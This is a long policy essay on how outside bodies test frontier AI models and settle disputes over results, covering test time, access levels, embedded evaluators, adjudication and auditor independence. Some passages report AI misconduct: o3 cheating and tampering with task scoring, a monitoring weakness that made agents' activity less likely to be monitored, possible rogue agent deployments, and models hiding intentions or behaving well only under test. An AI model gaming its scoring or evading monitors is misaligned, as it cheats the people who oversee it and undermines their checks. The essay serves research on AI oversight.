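Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or rerun failed tests.

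METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, was also short. It lasted 15 days and covered earlier versions of both models, according to OpenAI's system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR described its time as "relatively short", said it had tested the model with only simple software around it, and expected that more effort could produce higher scores. METR did not mean that it had less time than for o1, according to a clarification in *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

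METR still caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs. So a short test can reveal a fault but leaves a lot unexamined. On the office calendar, 15 calendar days would end around working day 11, when the graders would still have nearly half the transcripts to read.

Testing is sometimes rushed even when developers aren't responsible. For its 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which involved no company, METR spent roughly one working day per model trying to draw out the model's abilities, and listed this as a limitation. This suggests that METR's own capacity sometimes limited testing more than developers did, at least for models it could already use.

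The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives a better idea of what evaluators can learn from extra days. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, planned two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July 2026. OpenAI invited their three researchers back twice in August, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they had about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the main message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent.

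Even six days were not enough for people to read everything. The researchers had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents sometimes missed data or made up differences between datasets, and METR expects that other errors remain. The researchers got the extra visits because OpenAI offered them. An administering body's agreement should give it the right to more days, since it will seldom know at the start how many it needs.

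### What would the evaluators need to see?

In *Expanding External Access*, Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. These levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels described earlier.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Its answers and written reasoning, versions without safety training, and a switch for the safety filters | The system prompt, the tools, the broad subjects of its training, and how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 working days |
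| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the evaluators' own data, and the probability the model gives to each possible next word | The settings in use, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal states as it works, and full access to the safety filters | The contents of the training data, and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

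Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU code and call AL1 the minimum for the most capable models. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about what companies provide. By their own account, the evaluators who had a week with Claude did not get the time AL1 requires.

AL1 would cover most of the office test. The evaluators need to run the agent as customers will and read its reasoning, so that they can record when it mentions a test. They also need two things that AL1 doesn't include. Someone from the body has to be present when the developer computes the fingerprint, because an online connection to a model doesn't show which weights are running. The body also needs a signed answer from the developer on whether it trained the agent on the 300 tasks, because a list of broad training subjects won't show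 that.

Other protocols would need more access. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs AL2, because further training can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. The body would need AL3, which includes access to the model's internal states, to find out whether the office agent recognised the test without writing that down.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short window. For example, evaluators who can see the model's probabilities for each next word can reach a statistically firm result from fewer samples. That would probably help little with the office agent, which may go wrong only after a long series of actions. Deeper access also takes time to use, so AL3 for three days would be worth very little to evaluators.

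### Assessing companies instead of releases

METR has also tried a timetable that doesn't follow any company's launches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March. METR designed the exercise to be periodic and to cover whole companies, including their unreleased models.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval.

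METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not make these highly robust against security measures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed, so part of the time its conclusion could be expected to hold had already passed. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

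A common testing window prevents each company from choosing a flattering month. But METR let any company withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. An administering body could keep the common window and announce the participants at the start. It would need many more staff to test every office agent in the same month, however, because a team that starts a test every 12 working days can begin only about two a month.

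### Should evaluators stay permanently?

Charnock et al.'s *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that periodic assessments are too far apart. Developers often deploy new models internally, give them more tools and change how they are monitored. Evaluators based permanently inside the company could follow these changes, check that fixes last and investigate incidents without first negotiating access. They also would not have to relearn the company's systems for each assessment. US regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and a continuous presence at the largest banks.

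The main evidence comes from a temporary visit. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored, and METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of the infrastructure would have been unlikely to find this. METR also discovered that the system missed work that agents delegated to other agents, and Anthropic fixed this second fault within 24 hours. The visit is good evidence for having evaluators work inside the company, but weaker evidence for keeping them there, since three weeks were enough to find both faults and Charnock and colleagues cite no comparison between a resident team and repeated visits.

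At the rates above, stationing two permanent evaluators full-time at one developer would take as much working time as administering seven or eight tests. The evaluators might also grow too close to the developer's engineers, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review their findings. Where there are too few evaluators, Charnock et al. would temporarily accept periodic visits with no fixed end date, plus extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

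The office test can't be continuous, because the evaluators need a version that stays the same for the whole run. The main weakness of testing after a material change is that the developer decides what to report. A resident evaluator could remove that weakness, because they would see new weights or a new file-deleting tool arrive and could call for a test that week. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host embedded evaluators, but whether a resident could do this depends on the terms the companies set.

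## How does an evaluator's job differ from an adjudicator's?

On day 21 of the test calendar, the office developer reads in the draft report that its agent failed. The evaluators say the agent deleted a log in task 88. The developer replies that the agent only moved the log into an encrypted archive, which is still on the disk. However, the agent didn't keep the password needed to open the archive.

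The evaluators can describe all this precisely, but a better description won't settle whether the protocol forbade it. Someone has to decide, and the people who marked the action as a failure are badly placed to judge a complaint about their own mark. That decision is a job for an adjudicator, who settles a contested question by applying a standard. It differs from an evaluator's job in almost every detail:

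| | Evaluator | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the agent do, and under what conditions? | Did that action break the rule? |
| Source of evidence | Runs the tasks, reads the transcripts and looks for more if something is unclear | Relies mainly on what the two sides submit |
| Contact with the parties | Can question the developer's engineers informally | Hears both sides, and tells each what the other has said |
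| Uncertainty | Can report doubt, or that the evidence is insufficient | Has to decide anyway |
| Form of the result | Findings, with methods and limits | A decision, usually with reasons |
| Binding force | None | The parties must accept it |
| Appeal | Anyone can criticise the findings or repeat the test | Only on limited grounds, such as bias |
| Liability | May have to pay for careless work | Often immune, except for bad faith |

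The two jobs differ most in how they handle uncertainty. Suppose the recording of task 88 is damaged, and the evaluators think it 60% likely that nobody can recover the log. They can report that estimate and explain it, but an adjudicator has to decide whether the agent passes or fails. The agent fails if the evaluators only have to show that a breach is more likely than not, but passes on the same evidence if they have to show it beyond reasonable doubt. The protocol therefore has to specify who must prove what, and to what standard.

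Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information. An evaluator can stop at that finding, but an adjudicator who did so would leave the dispute unresolved.

Informal contact is useful to an evaluator, who can call an engineer, ask why the agent might have chosen encryption, and write down the answer. If an adjudicator made the same call without telling the evaluators, the evaluators would have no chance to respond to the engineer's evidence.

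The law often protects adjudicators from lawsuits because every decision disappoints somebody. Among the proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), Kalkar and colleagues list a US federal discussion draft from June 2026 that would make IVOs immune from suit except for wilful misconduct. This would give evaluators much of an adjudicator's protection without requiring them to give anyone a hearing.

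### Separating the jobs inside one organisation

Product certifiers already separate testing from deciding. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, nobody who evaluated a product may decide whether to certify it. An engineer might burn a fire door in a furnace and record that it held for 34 minutes. A colleague who had no part in the test then reads the results and decides whether the door qualifies for a 30-minute certificate. The certifier may hire an outside laboratory to burn the door, but it must make the decision itself. If the manufacturer appeals, someone who was not involved in the case must make or approve the decision on the appeal.

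This rule protects the decision from an engineer's attachment to their own work. It protects less against the certifier's wish to keep a customer, since the engineer and the colleague may both work for a company that wants the manufacturer's business next year. In the office test, the same rule would stop the senior reviewer from ruling on the developer's complaint, because that reviewer scored the unclear cases. Another member of the body's staff could rule on a small complaint, but someone outside the body has to decide a serious dispute between it and the developer.

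### Experts and arbitrators in English law

English law has two models for an outside decision. One is arbitration, in which the arbitrator works much like a judge. The Arbitration Act 1996 requires the arbitrator to give each side a reasonable opportunity to put its case and answer the other's. A court can enforce the award like a judgment, and will hear challenges to it only on limited grounds, such as a serious irregularity. The loser can't sue the arbitrator except for bad faith.

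In expert determination, a contract names a specialist, such as an accountant to value shares, and makes the specialist's answer final. Unless the contract says otherwise, the expert can investigate alone, rely on personal knowledge and decide without a hearing. Courts will generally uphold a wrong answer, such as an undervaluation of the shares, as long as the expert answered the question in the contract. A valuation of the wrong company's shares would not be binding.

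The expert has this freedom but can be sued for negligence. In *Arenson v Casson Beckman Rutley*, a man had sold shares to his uncle at the company auditors' valuation. Within months the company went public at a price that made the shares worth about six times as much. The House of Lords held that valuers have no general immunity and let the nephew's claim against the auditors go ahead.

A binding decision doesn't always require a hearing, so an administering body could use both hearings and expert determination. An expert could quickly decide whether a log in an archive that nobody can open counts as deleted. Expert determination would be a poor way to decide how much of a report to keep secret, because that depends less on technical knowledge than on whose interests should take priority.

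Either kind of decision binds only the people who agreed to it. A hospital considering buying the agent could still read about task 88 and reach its own view.

### What METR achieved without ruling

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can do by evaluating without adjudicating. METR questions the company about each report and publishes a critique.

The earliest of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical, reserving "critical" for those severe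 enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version has nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new, and no critical ones.

METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. An adjudicator who waited for the parties to raise the point might never have heard about it. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

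In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the one it received on 11 February and a later revision. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it dropped two significant and six minor issues because of the revisions. The conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible stayed the same. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR tells readers to prefer its review of the February version, which records its opinion of Anthropic's original submission.

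### The two May reviews

By May 2026, METR was more critical. The section it reviewed this time covered the risk that AI might automate scientific research, including AI research, and so speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

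The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

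METR wrote two slightly different versions of its review. The original treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), drops that issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. It also drops a minor issue, that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of its description of the survey question. In both versions, METR agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish that. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original risk report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

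METR could report both that Anthropic's evidence did not prove its case and that the risk was low. An adjudicator would have had to know exactly which question to rule on, and readers would have learned less from a single ruling.

METR's reviews in late 2026 show limits of the evaluator's role. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Their position was rather like that of an adjudicator who had received papers from only one side.

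An evaluator also has no power to decide. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR could publish its doubt, but it couldn't decide for Anthropic whether a threshold had been crossed.

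### Bowman's case for outside adjudicators

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, argued in 2024 that developers need outsiders who can take that further step. He was writing about safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

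Bowman expected that once models approached human-level ability, Anthropic wouldn't be able to list in advance the exact tests a safe model must pass, so it would have to write a safety case and judge it against high-level criteria. Inside the company, safety teams would build the case and separate teams would look for flaws in it. The board would then approve or reject the release, with support from outside partners and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a controlling role at Anthropic.

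Bowman thought the board would probably decide sensibly, but that outsiders would struggle to see why they should trust it. To show the problem, he proposed the "LeCun Test", presumably named after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of such dangers. In this test, another developer adopts Anthropic's safety policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. A good policy should still keep that developer safe, or at least make its failures obvious. Bowman found it hard to see how a policy could pass if the company's own board had the final say.

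Bowman's remedy was for developers to commit to deferring to particular outside organisations, possibly including government bodies, once those organisations had the technical skill. Ideally there would be several, trusted so widely across ideological lines that people would find it highly suspicious if a developer avoided any of them. Bowman called the need for such organisations the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic couldn't directly address. It couldn't do so because the organisations would have to be free of conflicts of interest with the companies they judged. This was his own opinion, not an Anthropic commitment.

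METR's reviews support his diagnosis. A sceptical manager could read the May review, note that METR found the evidence inadequate, and release the next model anyway. Anthropic's existing arrangements for outside scrutiny also haven't always been used. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so. METR's reviews of that report appeared later.

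### Who would supply the standard?

An adjudicator needs a standard, and Bowman's account explains why this one is hard to write. If nobody can list the right tests in advance, the adjudicator has only general criteria. A ruling that a model's risk is "acceptable" would then largely be the adjudicator's opinion about how much risk the public should bear.

A numerical limit would be firmer. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. But by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the office test, an adjudicator relying on direct observation would need about 30 million years without such an event to conclude that the risk was below that limit. The adjudicator would instead have to judge a long argument with uncertain evidence at each step.

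Buhl and colleagues do supply a rule for doubtful cases, which is to treat the system as unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. An adjudicator who applied that rule to Anthropic's original February 2026 report alone would probably have ruled against the company. METR's outside evidence favored the company, so an adjudicator would also need a rule on whether to consider evidence the developer hadn't submitted.

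The developer could write the standard, as it writes the office protocol. The adjudicator would then enforce the company's promises, which is useful if the promises are demanding. A legislature has a better claim to decide how many deaths at what probability are too many, since the people who would bear the risk elect it. But it is less likely to get the technical details right, so a separate standards body could write those.

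### Who would speak for the public?

Adjudication works best when somebody argues each side. A developer defending a safety case would send staff who know the model and want to release it. Bowman doesn't say who would argue against them.

METR comes closest to doing this in practice, but it doesn't represent any party. It has also agreed with the main conclusion in each of the reviews described above, so nobody has yet had to argue before a judge that Anthropic should withhold a model. An adjudicator could ask the developer hostile questions, but would then be doing the opponent's job and might find it harder to stay neutral.

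A possible answer is the special advocate used in British courts, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of someone who is not allowed to see secret evidence. An adjudicator could appoint a similar advocate, with access to the AI model and the unredacted risk report, to make the best case against release. The advocate would need technical help from the same small pool of people who evaluate models. It would also be unclear which members of the public the advocate represented, since a patient waiting for a new drug may want a model released sooner than someone worried about biological weapons does.

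### Dividing the work among several bodies

Kalkar and colleagues would give the outside assessor, or IVO, a much smaller job than Bowman had in mind. The IVO's findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", and other bodies would handle almost everything else.

| Function | Body responsible |
|---|---|
| Deciding which systems and risks require outside evaluation | Legislators |
| Writing the requirements and good practice for evaluations | Standards-setting bodies |
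| Checking that evaluation methods work | Validation institutions, such as research laboratories |
| Certifying individual evaluators | Accredited certification bodies |
| Licensing IVOs and reviewing the quality of their work | A designation and oversight body |
| Choosing and paying the IVO for each evaluation | A fund administrator |
| Ruling on what information a company must provide | An arbitration authority |
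| Giving another opinion on contested findings | A panel of one or more other IVOs |
| Deciding what the findings mean for release, use, purchase, insurance or liability | Regulators, buyers, insurers and courts |

Legislators choose the risks that the standard covers and standards bodies work out the details, but neither conducts evaluations. The arbitration authority handles only grievances between independent verification organizations and companies, so a worried customer cannot bring one. Members of the public would instead receive a statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limits, along with general findings from many evaluations.

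The two ways of handling disputes also differ in whether the outcome is binding. If a company refuses to hand over some records, it has to propose an alternative, and the arbitration authority makes a final and legally binding decision. If the company disputes a finding, the panel of other IVOs gives an independent opinion, and any remaining disagreement stays visible in the record. A non-binding opinion is sensible for a long report with many findings, since readers can follow the argument themselves. It isn't enough for the office test, where one disputed action decides whether the agent passes.

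Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bodies don't exist yet or have no mandate to do this work. An administering body that started next year would have to write its own dispute procedure into its agreement with each developer.

### Three disputes from the office test

An outside expert should decide whether encrypting the log in task 88 counts as deleting it. The protocol defines deleting a log as "removing it from the system", which the agent didn't do. But the developer wrote the rule to protect evidence, and nobody can read a log in an encrypted archive without the password.

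The body could appoint an expert who runs office networks and has no tie to the developer or the evaluators. The expert would receive the definition, the transcript and one page of argument from each side, and would have two working days to answer. The expert would consider anything the developer wrote about the meaning of the rule before the test, but not an explanation it thought of after seeing the result.

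If both readings still seemed reasonable, the expert could choose the one less favourable to the developer, because the developer wrote the rule. English courts sometimes treat ambiguous contract terms this way. The developer was in the best position to make the wording clear and would be more careful next time, though it might fairly complain that the body had approved the wording too. Whatever the expert decides, the report should describe the action, because a customer locked out of its own access log will care more about that than about the definition.

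A disagreement about a crash needs a different arrangement. Suppose the agent deletes a log just after the mail-server crash in task 140. The developer reads the draft report, says the crash confused the agent, and asks for a rerun. The protocol allows a rerun if a fault "materially changed the task".

The developer would never complain about a crash after which the agent behaved well, so anyone who considers only the developer's complaints will tend to throw out failures and keep passes. The fairest time to decide whether a crash voids a task is before anybody has complained. On day 9, when the evaluators replace void tasks, an engineer with no other part in the test should read the operator's record of every interruption, with the agent's later behaviour removed. If there were six interruptions, the engineer rules on all six without knowing which one preceded a deletion.

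A complaint on day 21 should then succeed only if the operator's record was wrong or incomplete, and an outside expert should decide whether it was. If the expert voids the task, the score comes from a replacement task. The report should still mention the deletion, because the crash that may have caused it could also happen on a real mail server.

Suppose the draft report quotes a sentence from the agent's hidden instructions and says the agent deletes logs only when that sentence is present. The developer calls the sentence a trade secret and wants to remove the whole passage. The evaluators think buyers need to know about it. Neither should decide whether the passage stays, because the developer benefits if it is removed and the evaluators want readers to see their most interesting finding.

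This dispute should go to an arbitrator who sees the full text and hears from both sides and from someone who speaks for readers. The arbitrator could use the standard in METR's reviews. METR judged Anthropic's redactions by asking what kind of material was missing, whether the public reason for removing it was sound, whether the redaction balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

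In its March 2026 review, METR applied these questions to five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but one of the four contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding. It also thought that some of the information in one passage could have been published with little harm, but it had no power to order this.

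A passage can often be summarised instead of being published in full or cut. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted details about how its models compared with earlier ones, and Anthropic's public report then described what it had shared with METR. The office arbitrator could likewise let the developer withhold the exact sentence but require a statement in the report that an instruction about saving disk space makes deletion more likely.

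Until the arbitrator decides, the body can publish the rest of the report and mark the gap. The developer might still have the right to block more than that under its contract with the body.

### Should the evaluators decide after all?

These arrangements may seem excessive for one office agent. The schedule allows only three days between the developer's comments and publication. The evaluators already know the transcripts, while an outsider would have to learn the protocol, the software and how the agent usually behaves before deciding anything. Experts are also scarce, and having some of them review the others' judgments seems wasteful.

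Combining the roles has respectable precedents. Buhl and colleagues note that the same organisation, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews a safety case and decides on it. English law also lets either party to most building contracts take a dispute to an adjudicator, who can investigate the facts personally and normally has 28 days to decide. The decision binds both parties until a court, an arbitrator or an agreement finally settles the dispute.

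An adjudicator can investigate, as long as they didn't produce the result in dispute. The building adjudicator meets this condition because they didn't build the wall. An evaluator who ruled on a complaint about task 88 would be defending their own work, however fast and well informed the ruling was.

Combining the roles would also weaken some of the evidence. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure because METR kept asking and the company was willing to look again. A developer's staff would probably be less forthcoming with someone who might later rule against them, and their lawyers would want to attend every call. Evaluators might change their habits too, since a grader who will have to defend a firm ruling has less reason to write down an uncertain estimate such as "60%".

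Adjudication needn't take many extra people. In the earlier example, strict conflict rules left 13 people who could run a test of a model's hacking ability. Three teams of four use 12 of them, so the thirteenth could settle disputes for all three teams. A panel of three adjudicators would leave ten evaluators, enough for only two teams, which is a good reason to use a single expert for technical disputes. Disputes about redaction need someone who understands confidentiality, and that person needn't be one of the 13.

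The stronger objection is about speed, and the body can meet most of it by borrowing the idea of a temporary decision. The senior reviewer can correct obvious slips, such as a wrong task number, immediately. For anything else, the evaluators' score stands until the outside decision arrives. The body publishes the report on day 25 with that score marked as disputed, and publishes the outside decision when it receives it.

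## Who would pay the evaluators, choose them and control what they publish?

An outside expert can settle a disputed score, but most scores are never disputed. If the office developer hires the evaluators, pays them and can edit their report, they have reason to be lenient with the agent in small ways that nobody will notice. Environmental auditors in India were in a similar position, and economists tested a remedy there in a randomised experiment.

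### The trial in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed a false report. But auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some never took them.

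Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly picked about half of the factories for a new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
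2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly, while the other factories reported paying 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

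Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke, but repeat checks found 59% over the limit. Auditors reported 73% of their particulate readings as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%. Out of every 100 readings under the old system, auditors reported about 85 as within the limit when only 56 were, so roughly a third of the passes were false. Under the new system, they reported 67 when about 62 were, so about 8% of the passes were false.

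Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one. Because their honesty depended on their incentives, better screening of auditors would have missed much of the problem. The higher fees did not leave auditors better off. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them.

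The factories also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate reading because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

### How much of this applies to AI?

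The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a factory could pay an auditor extra for a good report. Without random assignment, auditors could win business through a reputation for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip them.

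The package didn't end false reporting. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. AI testing differs from smoke testing in several important ways.

Repeat checks are harder to interpret for AI, because two honest runs can give different results. It would be better to have graders from another organisation read the transcripts of the first run. Suppose the first graders wrongly excused a forbidden action in five of the 300 transcripts. If the second group reads a random 60, it has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the five (1 − 0.8⁵). If there was only one, the chance is 20%. Since a single deletion fails the agent, the second group should also read every transcript that the first graders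 found doubtful.

The number of qualified organisations also differs. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, so a factory had little idea which one it would get. If an AI developer's evaluator were drawn from only three teams, the developer could guess fairly well which one it would be.

The auditors seem to have invented numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything like that. AI evaluators' bias is more likely to affect which objections they press or drop, and a flat fee might do less to change that.

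Auditors in the trial arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could switch on its filters just for the day, much as a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Changing how auditors are paid doesn't prevent this, but unannounced visits help.

The trial is good evidence about what happens when someone other than the factory pays its auditor. But because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, the trial doesn't show how to make factories, or AI developers, fund such a pool permanently.

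### The National Arbitration Forum

The history of the National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company that competed with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), is a warning to anyone designing an administering body. The Forum was formally separate from the credit card companies whose disputes with customers it handled.

In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum. She alleged that it persuaded lenders to name it in their contracts while hiding its extensive ties to the collection industry, according to Claims Journal's *Minnesota AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Firm* (2009). She also alleged that hedge funds linked to Axiant, a large debt collection agency, owned a stake in the Forum through an entity created to hide the connection, as ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties* reported. San Francisco's city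 attorney had already sued the Forum in 2008, calling it an "arbitration mill", according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General*.

The Forum had described itself as fair, diligent and neutral, and answered the Minnesota suit by citing studies of how often consumers prevail. But less than a week after Swanson sued, it agreed to stop arbitrating consumer debt disputes nationwide, according to MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009). A later court opinion by Judge Kloppenburg describes the agreement as a ban on taking any part in new consumer arbitrations. Because the Forum settled, the Minnesota allegations never went to trial.

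Concealed ownership is the easier problem to prevent, because an administering body can publish the names of its owners and funders and refuse money from anyone with a stake in the results. It is harder to stop one side from choosing the provider, which card companies did openly. According to critical testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), card companies draft the contract and usually name a particular arbitration provider in it. A lender that disliked the Forum's decisions could name another provider in its next contract, a choice cardholders did not have.

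The AAA also gets cases because businesses name it in their contracts. But the same testimony describes the Forum's financial interests as far more closely aligned with those of lenders and debt collectors than the AAA's, so dependence on repeat customers doesn't compromise every administrator equally. A body that administers AI developers' tests would be more exposed than either in one respect, because it might have only three customers. If each provided a third of its income, losing one could mean dismissing a third of its staff.

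### Leniency can spread without dishonesty

Suppose two honest bodies administer tests of office agents. One interprets ambiguous rules strictly and fails 30% of the agents it tests, while the other interprets them generously and fails 10%. Each starts with half of the customers. Developers stay with the same body if their agent passes and switch to the other for their next test if it fails.

After one round, the strict body has 40% of the customers, because it has lost 15% of the market and gained 5%. After five rounds, a year's work on the schedule described earlier, it has 27%. Its share then settles at 25%, where it gains as many customers each round as it loses. Three quarters of the tests now go to the generous body, although no evaluator has changed a score to please anyone. If the strict body relaxes its reading of the rules to survive, the average standard falls further.

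Random assignment would stop a developer that failed from choosing its next administering body. Publishing every failure and every change of administering body would also help, because buyers could see which developers had switched after a bad result.

An evaluator that takes no fees from AI companies can still depend on them. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, and it can't take gifts made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. Yet METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its joint assessment of four developers in early 2026. That need was one reason it let them withdraw silently. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite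 comparisons between companies, though buyers would probably have liked such comparisons.

METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations disclose such compromises so plainly. The companies couldn't cut METR's pay, but they could choose not to invite it back. An administering body has the same problem whenever it needs a developer's consent to enter.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms in 2026

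The leading developers' recent agreements with outside organisations show what they will accept voluntarily. In each case, the developer chose the organisation.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, the biosecurity group, has the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

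OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Apollo's published terms are the most detailed, and thezvi quotes many of them. An earlier pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, was stricter. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

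| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Right to say that something was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
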